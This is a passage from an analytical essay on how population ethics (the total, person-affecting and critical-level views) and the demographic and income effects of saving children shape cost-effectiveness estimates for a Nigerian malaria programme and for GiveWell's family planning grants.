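| 0 | 0 | 12,700 |
| 20% | 1,270 | 11,430 |
| 100% | 6,350 | 6,350 |

The programme's value from averted deaths alone stays above GiveWell's funding bar of 7,200 units unless the weight is more than about 87%. At a weight of 100%, the programme still does about five times as much good as the cash benchmark. The weight matters far more if r is 1, because the programme's value then falls from 12,700 units at a weight of 0% to nothing at 100%.

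Philosophers do not agree on a value for w. The question belongs to population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

### If every life counts

On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, whoever has it. A child who is never born would have had wellbeing too, so births gained or lost get a weight of 100%.

Suppose that r is 1. Without the programme, a hundred children die at age one, and their parents have a hundred more, who grow up. With the programme, the original hundred grow up and the others never exist. A hundred people reach adulthood either way. The saved children grow up a couple of years sooner than the replacements would have, but they also die sooner, so over whole lifetimes the timing makes almost no difference. Nearly all the remaining benefit is to the living, such as sparing families grief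 and mothers another pregnancy. Philosophers and donors call this the replacement problem. Because of it, someone who holds the total view reaches much the same verdict as an Epicurean, but for a completely different reason.

At an r of 0.5, half the benefit remains. The figure of 6,350 units is probably a little low, because it uses GiveWell's weight of 127, which includes a discount for infants that has no basis in the total view. If each of the fifty extra people lives 65 years, and each year is worth 2.3 units, the total is 7,475 units, just above the bar.

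However, anyone who subtracts the missing births should also add the survivors' descendants. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, points out that when a programme saves young people, their descendants' total wellbeing will generally be much greater than their own. He sees no mechanism that returns a population to its old path, so a few extra people now lead to some extra people in every later generation.

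On the gradual path for Nigerian fertility described earlier, an r of 0.5 led to about 12,000 extra person-years within a century, after subtracting the replacements and their descendants. If those years are worth as much as the saved children's own, the programme is worth about 23,000 units, nearly twice the standard figure. At an r of 0.33 it is worth about 31,000, and at an r of 1 it is still worth almost nothing. The total view can therefore raise or lower the estimated value of saving lives, depending heavily on r and on fertility decades from now. It also requires an estimate of how the extra people affect everyone else.

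The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. Saving a hundred children is very different from choosing between two such populations, but the same principle gives the missing births their full weight.

### Whether creating people can be neutral

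Most people want existing people to live longer, but they don't regard each child that a couple decides against having as a loss to the world. Broome quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's version of this view: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

On person-affecting views, only the welfare of people who exist anyway matters. The hundred one-year-olds already exist and would each lose decades of life by dying, but nobody loses anything when a couple doesn't conceive. Missing births and the descendants therefore both get a weight of 0, and the programme is worth 12,700 units whether r is 0, 0.5 or 1.

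Economists also leave out the births that follow from saving a life, usually without defending the choice. When they value safer roads, for example, they count the years gained by the people saved and ignore the children those people go on to have. Broome knew of only one economist who had counted descendants, in a theoretical paper from 1981.

Concern that the world already has enough people and that each new one uses up resources does not seem to explain this neutrality, because existing people use resources too. If a typical person's demands outweighed the good in their life, it would be hard to justify spending so much to keep people alive. Broome concludes that people regard a new person's wellbeing as neutral in itself. He says he shares the intuition but thinks it is mistaken as a claim about which outcomes are better.

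Greaves gives a short version of the argument in *Repugnant Interventions*. She compares three worlds that differ only in whether one extra person exists and how well off they are. The person doesn't exist in the first world, has a wellbeing of 5 in the second, and has a wellbeing of 100 in the third. If adding a person is neutral, the second and third worlds are both exactly as good as the first, and so as good as each other. But the third is clearly better than the second. Adding a person can therefore be neutral in this sense at no more than one level of wellbeing, whereas the intuition covers a wide range of ordinary lives.

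A defender of neutrality can reply that "neutral" doesn't have to mean "equally good". Someone choosing between careers in nursing and music may find neither better, and a small pay rise for nurses needn't make nursing the better choice, as it would if the two careers were exactly equal. Perhaps worlds with and without an extra person are hard to compare in the same way.

Broome objects that neutrality in this version is greedy, meaning that it cancels out real harms and benefits. Suppose that adding someone at a wellbeing of 5 makes the world neither better nor worse. Now suppose that the new person has 7 instead, but an existing person loses 1. This is better than adding the person at 5, because the same people exist and their total wellbeing is higher. If it were worse than adding nobody, then adding the person at 5 would be worse still, which contradicts the first assumption. So it isn't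 worse than adding nobody, even though its only effect on anyone who would have existed anyway is a harm.

Rabinowicz (2009) argues in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* that the intuition, correctly interpreted, survives Broome's criticisms. One can also accept some greediness. Someone who thinks every weight from 0 to 100% is reasonable could call one programme better than another only if it is better at every weight. If missing births count but descendants do not, the malaria programme is worth between 6,350 and 12,700 units, depending on the weight. It beats the cash benchmark at every weight, but it is neither better nor worse than a project at GiveWell's bar that has no effect on births.

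Another way to keep the intuition is to treat it as a claim about duties. A donor may owe help to a sick child but nothing to a child who hasn't been conceived, whatever the total good in each outcome. Broome allows for this, since his argument concerns only how good outcomes are. This is probably the most defensible form of the person-affecting position. But an evaluator who ranks programmes by total units of value can't easily use it, because that method ranks outcomes.

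Most people also make an exception for terrible lives, and think it bad to create someone who will mainly suffer. If some of the fifty children who are never born would have had such lives, that counts slightly in the programme's favour. Any descendants of the survivors who have such lives count against it.

### Setting a critical level

Critical-level views give a new life some credit, but only above a threshold:

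value of a new life = lifetime wellbeing − critical level

The threshold applies only to people whose existence depends on the programme. The hundred children exist either way, so their extra years count in full.

Suppose that each missing child would have lived 65 years at two points above neutral, a total of 130 WELLBYs. If the critical level is 104, the child's life would have added 26, or 20% of the full 130. The programme is then worth the 11,430 units in the table, or about 14,800 if a century of descendants on the gradual path is included. If the critical level is 156, each missing birth counts as a gain of the same size, and the programme is worth 13,970 units without descendants. Including them lowers its value to roughly 10,600, because each additional descendant counts as a loss.

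The result depends heavily on how well people's lives go. In IDinsight's interviews, poor Ghanaians and Kenyans rated their lives about 1.65 points above neutral, which comes to 107 WELLBYs over 65 years. With a critical level of 104, a new life like theirs would count for almost nothing, while a new life in a rich country would count for a great deal. A funder who adopted this view would have to accept that difference. Nobody has proposed a way to measure the critical level.

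A critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies that adding a life that is good for the person living it, but below that level, makes the world worse. Adding enough of these lives can then be worse than adding a few lives of misery. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, explains that such trade-offs are unavoidable, because several theorems show that no theory can satisfy every principle on certain short lists of attractive ones. Every theory therefore requires giving up some intuition, which makes it hard to be confident in any single weight, including 0.

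### Whether GiveWell's rankings depend on a disputed view

In 2016, Michael Dickens, who writes about charity evaluation, examined how these problems affected GiveWell's estimates. At the time, GiveWell estimated that AMF, the bed-net charity, did about ten times as much good per dollar as giving people cash, and counted each child's life saved as roughly 35 years of healthy life. Dickens argued that this made sense only if one believed both that extending lives is good because of the years it adds and that preventing people from existing isn't bad.

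Dickens tested the combination on an imaginary child called Afiya. She might never be born, she might be born and die of malaria, or she might be born and survive. If creating her is neutral, never being born is as good as either of the other outcomes. But surviving is 35 years better than dying, so the two can't both be as good as never being born. Dickens thought the best fix was to treat creating someone as bad if they will be less happy than they could have been. In that case, preventing Afiya's birth is at least 35 years better than letting her be born and die young, even though it leads to fewer years of happy life.

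Dickens favoured the total view, under which he thought AMF looked much less effective than GiveWell claimed. He relied on reading Roodman's review as showing that saving lives hardly changes the population, which is too strong a claim for the high-fertility countries where AMF mostly works. His more modest complaint is harder to answer. Donors were acting on the claim that AMF was ten times better than cash, but GiveWell's list of key assumptions didn't mention population ethics.

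Cotra gave GiveWell's answer in December 2016, in a reply to Plant, who had made a similar argument. She agreed that a total utilitarian should multiply the value of saving a child by 0.5 if each death leads to half a birth. But she didn't think this counted against GiveWell's estimate, because the median staff member already valued averting a young child's death at only 8 years of healthy life, when the child could expect to live about 65 more years. Even if three quarters of deaths led to a replacement birth, which Cotra thought too high, a total utilitarian would count 65 × 0.25, or about 16 years. Discounting later years and giving most weight to young adulthood reduced this to 9, still above the median staff member's 8.

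Cotra also pointed out that averting deaths under five made up only 37% of AMF's estimated benefit. Another 36% came from averting deaths at older ages, and the rest from gains in later income. Giving no value to saving young children would therefore reduce a donor's estimate of the total benefit by little more than a third. She invited donors to put their own values into the spreadsheet.

The reply was reasonable for the 2016 model but doesn't apply to the current one. GiveWell's current weight of 127 for saving a child equals about 55 years of healthy life, at 2.3 units per year. On the total view, before counting descendants, saving the same child is worth 32 or 33 years if r is 0.5 and 16 if r is 0.75. GiveWell's figure used to be lower than a total utilitarian's and is now well above it. Cotra's point about deaths at older ages doesn't apply to seasonal malaria medicine either.

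Dickens acknowledged in December 2016 that the new model no longer equated a saved life with a fixed number of years. In 2018 he wrote that most GiveWell staff still seemed to hold the view he had criticised and that he still thought GiveWell was substantially misjudging AMF. GiveWell hasn't since published a version of its malaria estimates for donors who hold the total view.

### Contraception as a test

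A funder that ignores missing births when it saves children should also ignore them when it pays for contraception, where they are much harder to overlook. Greaves suspects that many people who support both causes haven't noticed a conflict. She imagines a couple who would have six children, three of whom would die in infancy. If a donor funds only child health, all six grow up. If the donor also funds family planning, the couple have three children, and all three grow up. The same number of people then reach adulthood as if the donor had done nothing, so the two programmes together neither give more people full lives nor reduce the adult population. Their joint effect is three fewer short lives, which may be a good thing.

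Greaves argues that a funder who holds the total view has to compare the good in an extra life with the harm that an extra person does to others. If the good is larger, child health looks attractive and family planning probably doesn't. If the harm is larger, the reverse is true. A funder who holds a person-affecting view can consistently support both, because contraception helps women and children who would exist anyway.

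In April 2025, GiveWell estimated that a year of modern contraception is worth about 0.7 units of value to a woman who wants it and would otherwise go without, and to her family. GiveWell gave zero value to the lives that don't occur as a result. The benefits it counted are better health (about 0.23), less anxiety and more control over pregnancy (0.23), more resources for existing children (0.19) and higher earnings for the woman (0.05).

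The weight given to lost births can decide whether the contraception programme does net good or net harm. A year of contraception prevents about 0.3 unintended pregnancies, but most of them would have ended in abortion or miscarriage, or in a birth the mother wanted later, which GiveWell assumes she still has. Only about 0.05 would have been births she never wanted. So about twenty years of contraception prevent one person from existing and produce about 14 units of benefit. GiveWell values averting a newborn's death at 84 units, so the programme does net harm if the missing life is worth more than 17% of that, which GiveWell rounds to about 20%. Applying the same 20% to the malaria programme reduces its value by only a tenth.

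GiveWell consulted ethicists, family planning organisations, staff and donors, and gives several reasons for choosing zero:

- Philosophers don't agree on a value.
- Most of the staff and donors it spoke to were comfortable with zero, and many of them mentioned respect for women's choices about reproduction.
- In recent surveys in five African countries, between 20% and 50% of women and men wanted no more children.
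- Many governments in poor countries, and the World Health Organization, support family planning.

These are mostly reasons to think contraception is worthwhile overall. They don't show that the missing lives have no value. Parents can decide against another child because of the burden on themselves and their other children, even though the child might have had a good life. A government can support family planning because it thinks the benefits exceed the losses, without thinking the losses are zero.

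Respect for women's choices is a stronger reason to count a birth prevented by contraception as zero, but it is better used to limit what funders may do than to set the value of a life. It would be wrong to keep contraception from a woman in order to raise the population. But a funder that spends its money on malaria instead isn't withholding contraception, as some of the people GiveWell consulted pointed out. GiveWell also includes a woman's sense of control in its 0.23 units for wellbeing, so using autonomy to set the missing life at zero would partly count it twice.

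Disagreement among philosophers seems to support a weight somewhere between the extremes. Some of those GiveWell consulted said that uncertainty is a reason to discount missing lives rather than ignore them. Zero is at one end of the usual range, and a weight of 17% is enough to reverse the conclusion. But giving every missing birth a substantial weight has awkward implications too. Birth rates tend to fall as countries develop, so girls' education and economic growth would count as causing a large loss. Someone could accept this and still think development is good overall, but few people who support these causes have counted that loss.

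GiveWell says it is highly uncertain about the choice and has not looked deeply into what people in poor countries think about it. Its spreadsheet lets donors enter another value, and it has considered offering a fund that leaves out family planning.

### How consistent the treatment is

Giving missing births no value is at least consistent with how GiveWell treats malaria programmes, where it deducts nothing for replacement births and gives no credit for descendants. GiveWell also avoids a mistake that *How not to count the health benefits of family planning* identifies in two influential health-economic analyses. The analysts credited contraception with preventing the deaths of children who would have died young, because it prevented the pregnancies, but ignored the lives of the babies who would have survived, so preventing a birth can look like saving a life.

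GiveWell treats household resources less consistently, counting what a family saves when a birth is averted but not what it spends when a child survives. It suggests that the cases differ because a child's death goes against the parents' wishes, while averting an unwanted birth fulfils them. It also suggests that planned children may strain a family less, since births are often unwanted because money is already short. That would justify counting a smaller cost for a surviving child, but not leaving the cost out. Whether parents wanted a child affects how they feel about the child, but not a sibling's share of food or school fees. GiveWell admits that it has no fully developed argument for the distinction.

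Births that contraception delays raise a deeper problem. GiveWell credits contraception with about 0.1 units a year for these delays, because babies born at a better time are less likely to die or fall ill. But a child conceived two years later comes from a different egg and sperm, so it is a different child, and nobody is healthier than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. On the total view, replacing a sicker child with a healthier one is an improvement, but on a strict person-affecting view it benefits neither child, and roughly a seventh of the value of contraception disappears. GiveWell ignores potential children when contraception prevents them, but compares them when contraception changes which of them is born. A funder could defend that combination, for example by valuing better lives among whoever is born but not extra lives. It would then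 need to explain why averting a death is worth the same whether or not the parents would have had another child to replace the one who died.

### The grants made since

GiveWell has acted on its estimate by funding family planning. In June 2025 it recommended $159,655 to the Access to Medicines Initiative for contraceptive supplies in Katsina, in northern Nigeria. That September it recommended $6.3 million for MSI Reproductive Choices to send mobile teams to remote communities in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. In February 2026 it approved $10 million for the United Nations Population Fund to buy contraceptives and other supplies. GiveWell's *UNFPA Supplies Partnership* (2026) estimates that this grant is 19 times as cost-effective as the cash benchmark. GiveWell's *Finding the Bottlenecks in Family Planning Access* puts its recent family planning grants at around $20 million by August 2026.

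The estimated value of the mobile teams depends heavily on the weight given to missing lives. GiveWell's *MSI Reproductive Choices* (2026) puts the programme at 10 to 14 times the benchmark and estimates that it will avert about 160,000 unintended pregnancies. If those pregnancies follow the pattern in GiveWell's general model, about 26,000 would have led to births the mother never wanted. GiveWell credits the grant with about 400,000 units before adjusting for unwanted contraception and for money that others would have spent. Giving the 26,000 missing lives 20% of a newborn's weight would subtract about 440,000 units, and giving them full weight would subtract about 2.2 million.

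GiveWell's main worries about the grant are that some women may receive contraception they don't want, especially implants and coils that only a trained provider can remove, and that perhaps half of the women's contraceptive use would have happened anyway. It is paying for independent surveys and visits by researchers posing as clients to learn more about both. Those studies can't show what a life that never begins is worth. GiveWell's *Family Planning Mobile Outreach* (2026), published in August, keeps that value at zero and lists the decision among the ways the estimate could be wrong.

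## Estimating the effect on incomes

The people a programme adds to the population affect other people, whatever weight an evaluator gives to their own lives. A child who survives needs food, a place in school and, later, land or a job, but also grows up and works. Thousands of other children who took the same malaria medicine may earn more as adults because they were ill less often. The net effect is fairly easy to estimate within a family, but economists disagree about whether better health has raised or lowered income per head across a whole country.

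### One more child in the household

Suppose that a couple with three children spend everything they earn, and that each child consumes half as much as an adult. Their income then covers 3.5 adult shares. If a fourth child survives, it has to cover four, and everyone else's consumption falls by an eighth. Counted in doublings of consumption, as GiveWell's units are, the cost to the other five people is:

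5 × log₂(4 ÷ 3.5) = 0.96 units a year

Between the saved child's first and fifteenth birthdays, that comes to about 13 units, roughly a tenth of the 127 that GiveWell assigns to averting the death. If half of such deaths would have led the parents to have another child, who would also have needed feeding, the net loss falls to about 7. Discounting later years at 4%, the rate GiveWell uses for income, reduces it to about 5.

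That is in line with GiveWell's figure of under 5%. When GiveWell added the effect to a simple model of seasonal malaria medicine, the total fell by 2%. Figures this low are reasonable where parents replace about half of the children who die. Where few parents do, the reduction could be closer to 10%.

A survivor may repay some of the cost as an adult by supporting their parents. Raising two ageing parents' consumption by 10% for fifteen years is worth about 4 units to them. But the survivor then has less to spend, so this mostly moves the cost from the family to the person the programme saved.

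Higher adult incomes among the children who would have lived anyway are a much larger offset. GiveWell attributes 25% to 40% of the benefit of bed nets to this effect. If the share for the Nigerian programme were 25%, later income would add at least 4,200 units to the 12,700 from averted deaths, while crowded households would take away 500 to 700. But the evidence for the income gains comes partly from old malaria campaigns outside Africa, and the estimate leaves out the effect of a larger population on wages and land.

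### More people sharing land and capital

When the survivor leaves home, the family has one fewer person to feed, but the country still has one more worker using its land, roads, machines and buildings. Economists describe this with a production function, which gives total output for any combination of inputs. A simple version is:

output = productivity × labour^a × capital^b × land^(1 − a − b)

Each exponent is that input's share of national income. Productivity covers everything that lets the same inputs produce more, including healthier workers. Because the exponent on labour is below 1, doubling the workforce on the same land with the same machines less than doubles output. If the same proportion of people work as before, then:

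new income per head ÷ old = productivity growth factor × (population growth factor)^(−s)

Here s is the combined share of the inputs that don't grow. Suppose that better health raises life expectancy by 10%. *Disease and Development* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2007) estimates that population rises by 1.7% to 2% for each 1% rise in life expectancy, so population would rise by 17% to 20%. If s is one third, income per head would be multiplied by 1.17^(−1/3) to 1.20^(−1/3), or 0.95 to 0.94. Average income would therefore fall by 5% to 6%, and productivity would have to rise by about as much to offset the loss.

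That example holds land fixed and lets capital grow as fast as the population. In practice, capital may not grow at all for some years, and it may lag behind the population even later because people are saving from lower incomes. Acemoglu and Johnson assume equal shares of one third for land, capital and labour, as in a mainly agricultural economy. *When Does Improving Health Raise GDP?* (Ashraf, Lester and Weil, 2009) assumes 10% for land, 30% for capital and 60% for labour. The table shows the fall in income per head when population rises by 17% to 20% and productivity doesn't change.

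| Assumed shares | Capital stays fixed | Capital grows through saving |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Johnson | 10% to 11% | 8% to 9% |
| Ashraf and colleagues | 6% to 7% | 2% to 3% |

The loss is therefore largest in the first decades and shrinks as people build more houses, workshops and roads. How much of the loss remains depends on land, which here means every input that people can't make more of, including oil in Nigeria.

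### The health campaigns of the 1940s

The production function can't show how much better health raises productivity, so economists have looked for a time when health improved for reasons unrelated to income. Acemoglu and Johnson chose the 1940s and 1950s. Within about a decade, penicillin made most bacterial infections curable, streptomycin did the same for tuberculosis, and DDT cut malaria sharply. The new World Health Organization helped spread these methods to poor countries, many of which had played no part in developing them.

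Countries that were growing fast may also have spent more on health, so a simple comparison of health and income would mislead. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore calculated a measure they call predicted mortality. For each country, they added up the death rates from 15 infectious diseases in 1940, then set each disease's rate to zero from the date when an effective treatment became available worldwide. A country with many deaths from tuberculosis and malaria in 1940 has a large predicted fall in deaths, whether or not its government later managed the economy well.

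Predicted mortality tracks actual changes in life expectancy. The average country's predicted fall was 470 deaths a year per 100,000 people, which corresponds to a gain of about 10.5 years of life expectancy. The actual gain from 1940 to 1980 was 17 years. Predicted mortality is also unrelated to changes in life expectancy, population or income between 1900 and 1940, as it should be, because the treatments did not yet exist.

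The table gives the estimated effect of each 1% rise in life expectancy.

| Outcome | 47 countries, 1940–80 | 47 countries, 1940–2000 | 36 poorer countries, 1940–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | +1.67% | +1.96% | +2.04% |
| Total income | +0.32% | +0.42% | −0.39% |
| Income per head | −1.32% | −1.51% | −2.35% |

None of the effects on total income differs reliably from zero. The effects on income per head do differ reliably from zero, although the range around the first estimate, −1.32%, is wide, from about −0.2% to −2.4%. The results are similar for income per person of working age, so a surge in the number of children doesn't explain them.

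These figures are hard to accept. If life expectancy rises from 40 to 60, they imply that the population doubles, total income grows by 14% and income per head falls by about 40%. The added half of the population would increase output by only about a seventh of what the original half produced. Acemoglu and Johnson call the small effect on total income a potential puzzle. A production function reproduces their results only if the land share is around one third, which they consider quite large, and better health barely raises productivity.

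The main sample contains no African countries, because there are no reliable figures for life expectancy there in 1940. Adding African data from 1950 onwards barely changed the results, but those data may be poor. Acemoglu and Johnson (2006) warned in an earlier version, *Disease and Development*, that the findings might not apply today, because AIDS kills adults in their most productive years, while many of the diseases controlled after 1940 mainly killed children. Seasonal malaria medicine is closer to the older campaigns in this respect.

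### Whether unhealthy countries were already set to grow slowly

*Disease and Development Revisited* (Bloom, Canning and Fink, 2013) objects that the earlier study ignores how healthy each country was at the start. Children who are often ill tend to learn less and grow up less productive. A country with very poor health in 1940 would have had less productive workers in the 1950s and 1960s, so its economy might have grown slowly even if no treatments had arrived. The countries with the poorest health in 1940 also gained the most years of life afterwards, so slow growth and fast health gains would appear together without one causing the other.

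Life expectancy in 1940 and its later growth are almost impossible to separate in these data, because their correlation across the 47 countries is −0.97. When Bloom and colleagues control for life expectancy in 1940, a plain comparison switches from a loss to a gain, with income per head about 3.7% higher for each 1% rise in life expectancy. When they use predicted mortality to isolate the causal effect, the estimate becomes −22%, with a standard error of 81, which is too imprecise to show whether the effect is positive or negative. *A Review of Disease and Development* (Liu 2021) reproduces both results.

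The positive figure isn't believable either. It is one of several estimates by Bloom and colleagues in which each extra year of life expectancy raises income by 5% to 15% over sixty years. They suspect that initial life expectancy is partly a proxy for education or social trust. Their work is a strong criticism of the original study, but it is weak evidence that health made countries rich.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2014), in *Disease and Development*, replied with three further checks. First, they took account of life expectancy in 1900, which is less closely tied to predicted mortality than the 1940 figure. The estimated loss for 1940–80 shrank from 1.3% to 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero, but for 1940–2000 it was still 0.9%. Second, they used a different method to fit the equation Bloom and colleagues had proposed, and got losses close to the original ones. Third, they subtracted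 the largest delayed benefit that studies of individuals could support, and the remaining effect was still negative. These checks are better evidence that there is no sign of a gain than they are for any particular loss.

Hansen and Lønstrup (2013), in *The Rise of Life Expectancy and Economic Growth in the 20th Century*, argue that two dates per country are too few to test the objection while also allowing for each country's permanent features. They added 1900, which limited them to the 35 countries with income data for that year. When life expectancy grew 10 percentage points faster over forty years, income per head grew about 20 points less, or 0.46 points a year. This held whether or not they accounted for earlier health. But they used the same disease data, so any hidden fault in predicted mortality would affect their results too.

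Hansen's other results are less negative. Separate studies by Hansen, which Hansen and Lønstrup cite, found that the same health improvements increased human capital, the skills and knowledge that make workers productive. *The effects of adult and non-adult mortality on long-run economic development* (Herzer and Nagel, 2017) lists a 2014 paper by Hansen among those that found no robust effect of life expectancy on growth.

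Two further results matter for a programme that saves young children in Nigeria. Cervellati and Sunde, using the same approach as Acemoglu and Johnson, found that longer lives raised income per head only in countries where birth rates had begun their long decline. Elsewhere the effect was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Nigeria's birth rate has begun to fall but still has far to fall. Herzer and Nagel studied 20 countries from 1800 to 2010 and found that fewer deaths among adults, especially the middle-aged, raised income in the long run, while fewer deaths before age 21 had no effect on it.

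Spence and Lewis (2009), in *Health and Growth*, a volume for a commission of political leaders and economists, call the national evidence "muddy and inconclusive". That still fairly describes the studies above, but these studies do give good reason to doubt the very large gains that some economists once promised. For example, Gallup and Sachs argued in 2001 that wiping out malaria could raise growth per head in sub-Saharan Africa by as much as 2.6 percentage points a year.

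### How long a gain would take to arrive

Ashraf and colleagues avoided the problems of comparing countries by simulating an economy, using results from studies of individuals. In the simulation, life expectancy rose immediately from 40 to 60, and birth rates adjusted over fifty years. Income per head was about 15% higher in the long run, but it could be as much as 5% lower for the first thirty to forty years or more.

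Part of the delay comes from the ratio of dependants, meaning children and old people, to people of working age:

income per head = income per person of working age ÷ (1 + dependants per person of working age)

Better health saves many children, who can't work for years. In the simulation, the ratio of dependents to people of working age rises from 0.69 to a peak of 0.79 about fifteen years after health improves. It then falls to 0.64 as the survivors start work and families have fewer children. If income per person of working age didn't change, income per head would be nearly 6% below its initial level when the ratio peaked and 3% above it in the end.

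The shares that Ashraf and colleagues assume allow a rough breakdown of the 15% gain in income. Better health makes each worker 15% more productive, which raises income by about 13% once capital has adjusted. The population ends up 50% larger than it would have been, which lowers income by about 6% because land is limited. A higher ratio of workers to dependants adds 3%. Together these effects raise income by 9% or 10%, and longer schooling and a more experienced workforce presumably account for the rest.

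The income gain depends heavily on birth rates falling. Ashraf and colleagues assume that they fall enough within fifty years to return population growth to its earlier rate, and admit that this timescale may be optimistic for Africa. If Nigerian families stay large for longer, each group of survivors will soon have many children of their own, and the ratio of dependants to working-age adults will take longer to fall.

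In the simulation, eradicating malaria alone from a typical country in sub-Saharan Africa lowers income per head at first and raises it by only about 2% in the long run. Eradicating tuberculosis raises income per head from the start, because tuberculosis mostly strikes adults of working age. By contrast, African leaders said in their Abuja Declaration of 2000 that malaria had left African countries 37% poorer than they would otherwise have been.

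### The AIDS epidemic and income per head

If adding people lowers a country's average income, an epidemic that reduces its population should raise it. Alwyn Young applied this reasoning to AIDS in South Africa in *The Gift of the Dying* (2005). The epidemic would kill workers and leave orphans with less schooling. But Young estimated that it would also sharply reduce births, because people would avoid unprotected sex and a shortage of workers would raise women's wages. With fewer people sharing the same capital, income per head in Young's model stayed higher than it would have been without the epidemic.

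Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan (2010), in *HIV and Fertility Revisited*, traced this result to missing data. South Africa had no HIV figures before 1990, so Young entered zero for every earlier year, and those years made up two thirds of the observations. When they used only data from 1990 to 1998, the estimated effect of HIV on births changed from clearly negative to clearly positive. With that estimate, Young's model predicts that HIV makes later generations poorer.

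Their estimate has problems too. It implies that births would be about five times as high if everyone were infected with HIV, and Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan suspect that births were rising during those years anyway. They draw no general conclusion. The multi-country HIV studies mentioned earlier found no clear effect on births.

Young later extended the argument to 27 African countries in *In sorrow to bring forth children*. Births again fell where HIV spread, and women wanted fewer children and used more contraception. Young calculated that fewer dependants and more capital per person would outweigh the lost workers and the orphans' lost schooling. The gain would be enough to pay for $5,100 of care for each adult dying of AIDS without making later generations worse off.

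Other growth models had already given similar results. According to Bell, Devarajan and Gersbach, these models typically predict that AIDS slows total growth by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points a year but speeds up growth per head. Some economists responded by adjusting other parts of their models, for example by diverting savings away from new capital.

A malaria programme prevents deaths, whereas the epidemic in these models causes them, and the people it saves are younger than those the epidemic kills. Someone who dies of AIDS at thirty has already been raised and educated and is usually working. Most of the cost of raising and educating a one-year-old is still to come, so saving the child adds a dependant first and a worker about fourteen years later.

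### Adults who escaped malaria as children

The best evidence that preventing malaria raises incomes comes from comparing people within a country. *Malaria Eradication in the Americas* (Bleakley 2010) studies campaigns in the United States around 1920 and in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico around 1955. New technology made the campaigns possible, so they weren't simply a result of local prosperity. Malaria fell most in the areas where it had been most common. Children born in those areas after the campaigns had larger gains in adult income over the previous generation than children born in areas with little malaria.

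GiveWell relied partly on this research when it valued malaria charities, so it had the work checked. GiveWell's *Revisiting the evidence on malaria eradication in the Americas* mostly confirmed the findings, more confidently for the three Latin American countries than for the American South. The replication paper, *Comment*, used later and larger census samples and corrected some coding errors, which made little difference. Earnings in the most malarious regions rose unusually fast at about the time one would expect if eradication was the cause.

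The gains seem to have been smaller in India, which ran a national campaign in the 1950s. *Early-life malaria exposure and adult outcomes* (2010) reports that men who grew up after the campaign lived in households with modestly higher consumption per person.

Africa's main malaria parasite kills far more often than the main parasites elsewhere. *Malaria Eradication and Economic Outcomes in Sub-Saharan Africa* gives this as a reason why results from other regions may not apply there, and studies a 1959–60 campaign in south-western Uganda, one of very few attempts to eliminate malaria in sub-Saharan Africa. Because the parasite is deadlier, controlling it adds more people to the population for each illness prevented. More of the survivors may also be frail children who would otherwise have died, which would hold down average earnings.

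Even a perfect study of this kind couldn't show how better health affects a country's income per head. Everyone in the study lives in the same economy, so if a larger population lowered wages across the country, it would lower them for both groups and leave the gap between them unchanged. Healthier people may also earn more partly by getting jobs that others would have had. Bleakley's results can therefore be right about individuals even if Acemoglu and Johnson are right that income per head didn't rise.

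### From national campaigns to a hundred children

The campaigns of the 1940s changed whole societies within a few decades. They treated adults as well as children in countries where most people farmed, and they increased the number of schoolchildren faster than governments could build schools. A programme that averts a hundred deaths does none of this and won't visibly change wages in Nigeria. Its effect on any one person's income is too small to measure.

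A tiny effect on many people can still add up. If a 1% larger population lowers income per head by 0.33%, and everyone shares the loss in proportion to their income, then each added person costs everyone else together about a third of an average income every year. In GiveWell's units, the yearly cost is:

percentage fall in income per head for each 1% rise in population × 1.44

The factor of 1.44 converts a small proportional loss into doublings of consumption. With a replacement ratio of 0.5, the programme adds about 50 people who live another 65 years, or 3,250 person-years. The next table shows the loss to everyone else. It leaves out the survivors' descendants and does not discount later years.

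| Assumption | Fall in income per head for each 1% rise in population | Cost per added person-year | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land share of 10%, capital adjusts | 0.14% | 0.2 units | 700 units |
| Fixed-factor share of one third | 0.33% | 0.5 units | 1,600 units |
| Acemoglu and Johnson's estimates for 1940–80 | 0.79% | 1.1 units | 3,700 units |
| Added people produce nothing | 1% | 1.4 units | 4,700 units |

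These totals include the survivors' childhoods, so adding the household costs worked out earlier would count them twice. Even in the last row, the 12,700 units from averted deaths fall only to 8,000, still above GiveWell's funding bar of 7,200. But if there are fewer replacement births, with a replacement ratio of 0.2, Acemoglu and Johnson's figure brings the total down to about 6,800, which is below the bar.

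The table probably overstates the harm, because it assumes that newcomers receive an equal share of national income. If they earn only what their own work adds, other people's total income stays about the same. Wages fall slightly, and the owners of land and capital gain about as much as workers lose. This shift still does some harm, since workers are usually poorer than owners. But resources that a government shares out, such as oil revenue, must be divided among more people.

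Better health among the other children could easily outweigh these losses. The programme treats about 57,000 children. If a season of medicine raised their adult incomes by 0.05% over forty working years, the gain would cancel the 1,600 units in the second row. A rise of about 0.11% would cancel Acemoglu and Johnson's 3,700. Nobody has measured effects this small, but Bleakley's results make them plausible.

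Income per head can also fall while people as a whole become better off. Suppose ten people join a hundred who have equal incomes, and the fixed-factor share is one third. Everyone's income falls to about 3% below the original level, so the first hundred together lose 4.6 units a year. At 2.3 units for a year of healthy life, the ten newcomers gain 23. An evaluator who looked only at average income would record a loss, and by the same standard would count the AIDS epidemic in Young's model as a success. Ashraf and colleagues say that the effect of health on income matters little for welfare compared with the lives saved and suffering avoided.

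The comparison is much closer for an evaluator who gives less weight to survival. If averting a death were worth half as much, as in GiveWell's separate budget for raising incomes, a year of life would be worth 1.15 units. On Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, others lose 1.14 units for each added person-year.

The choice of moral view matters more once descendants are included. On the gradual path for Nigerian fertility, the programme adds about 12,000 person-years within a century. At Acemoglu and Johnson's rate, the resulting loss to other people would be about 13,700 units, if the effect lasted that long. Someone who holds the total view also counts the descendants' own lives, and would value the programme at about 23,000 units before subtracting that loss and 9,300 after. Someone who counts the loss but gives the descendants' lives no weight would subtract it from only 12,700 units, and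 would conclude that the programme does slightly more harm than good. With a fixed-factor share of one third, the loss is about 5,800 units, and that person would put the programme just below GiveWell's bar.

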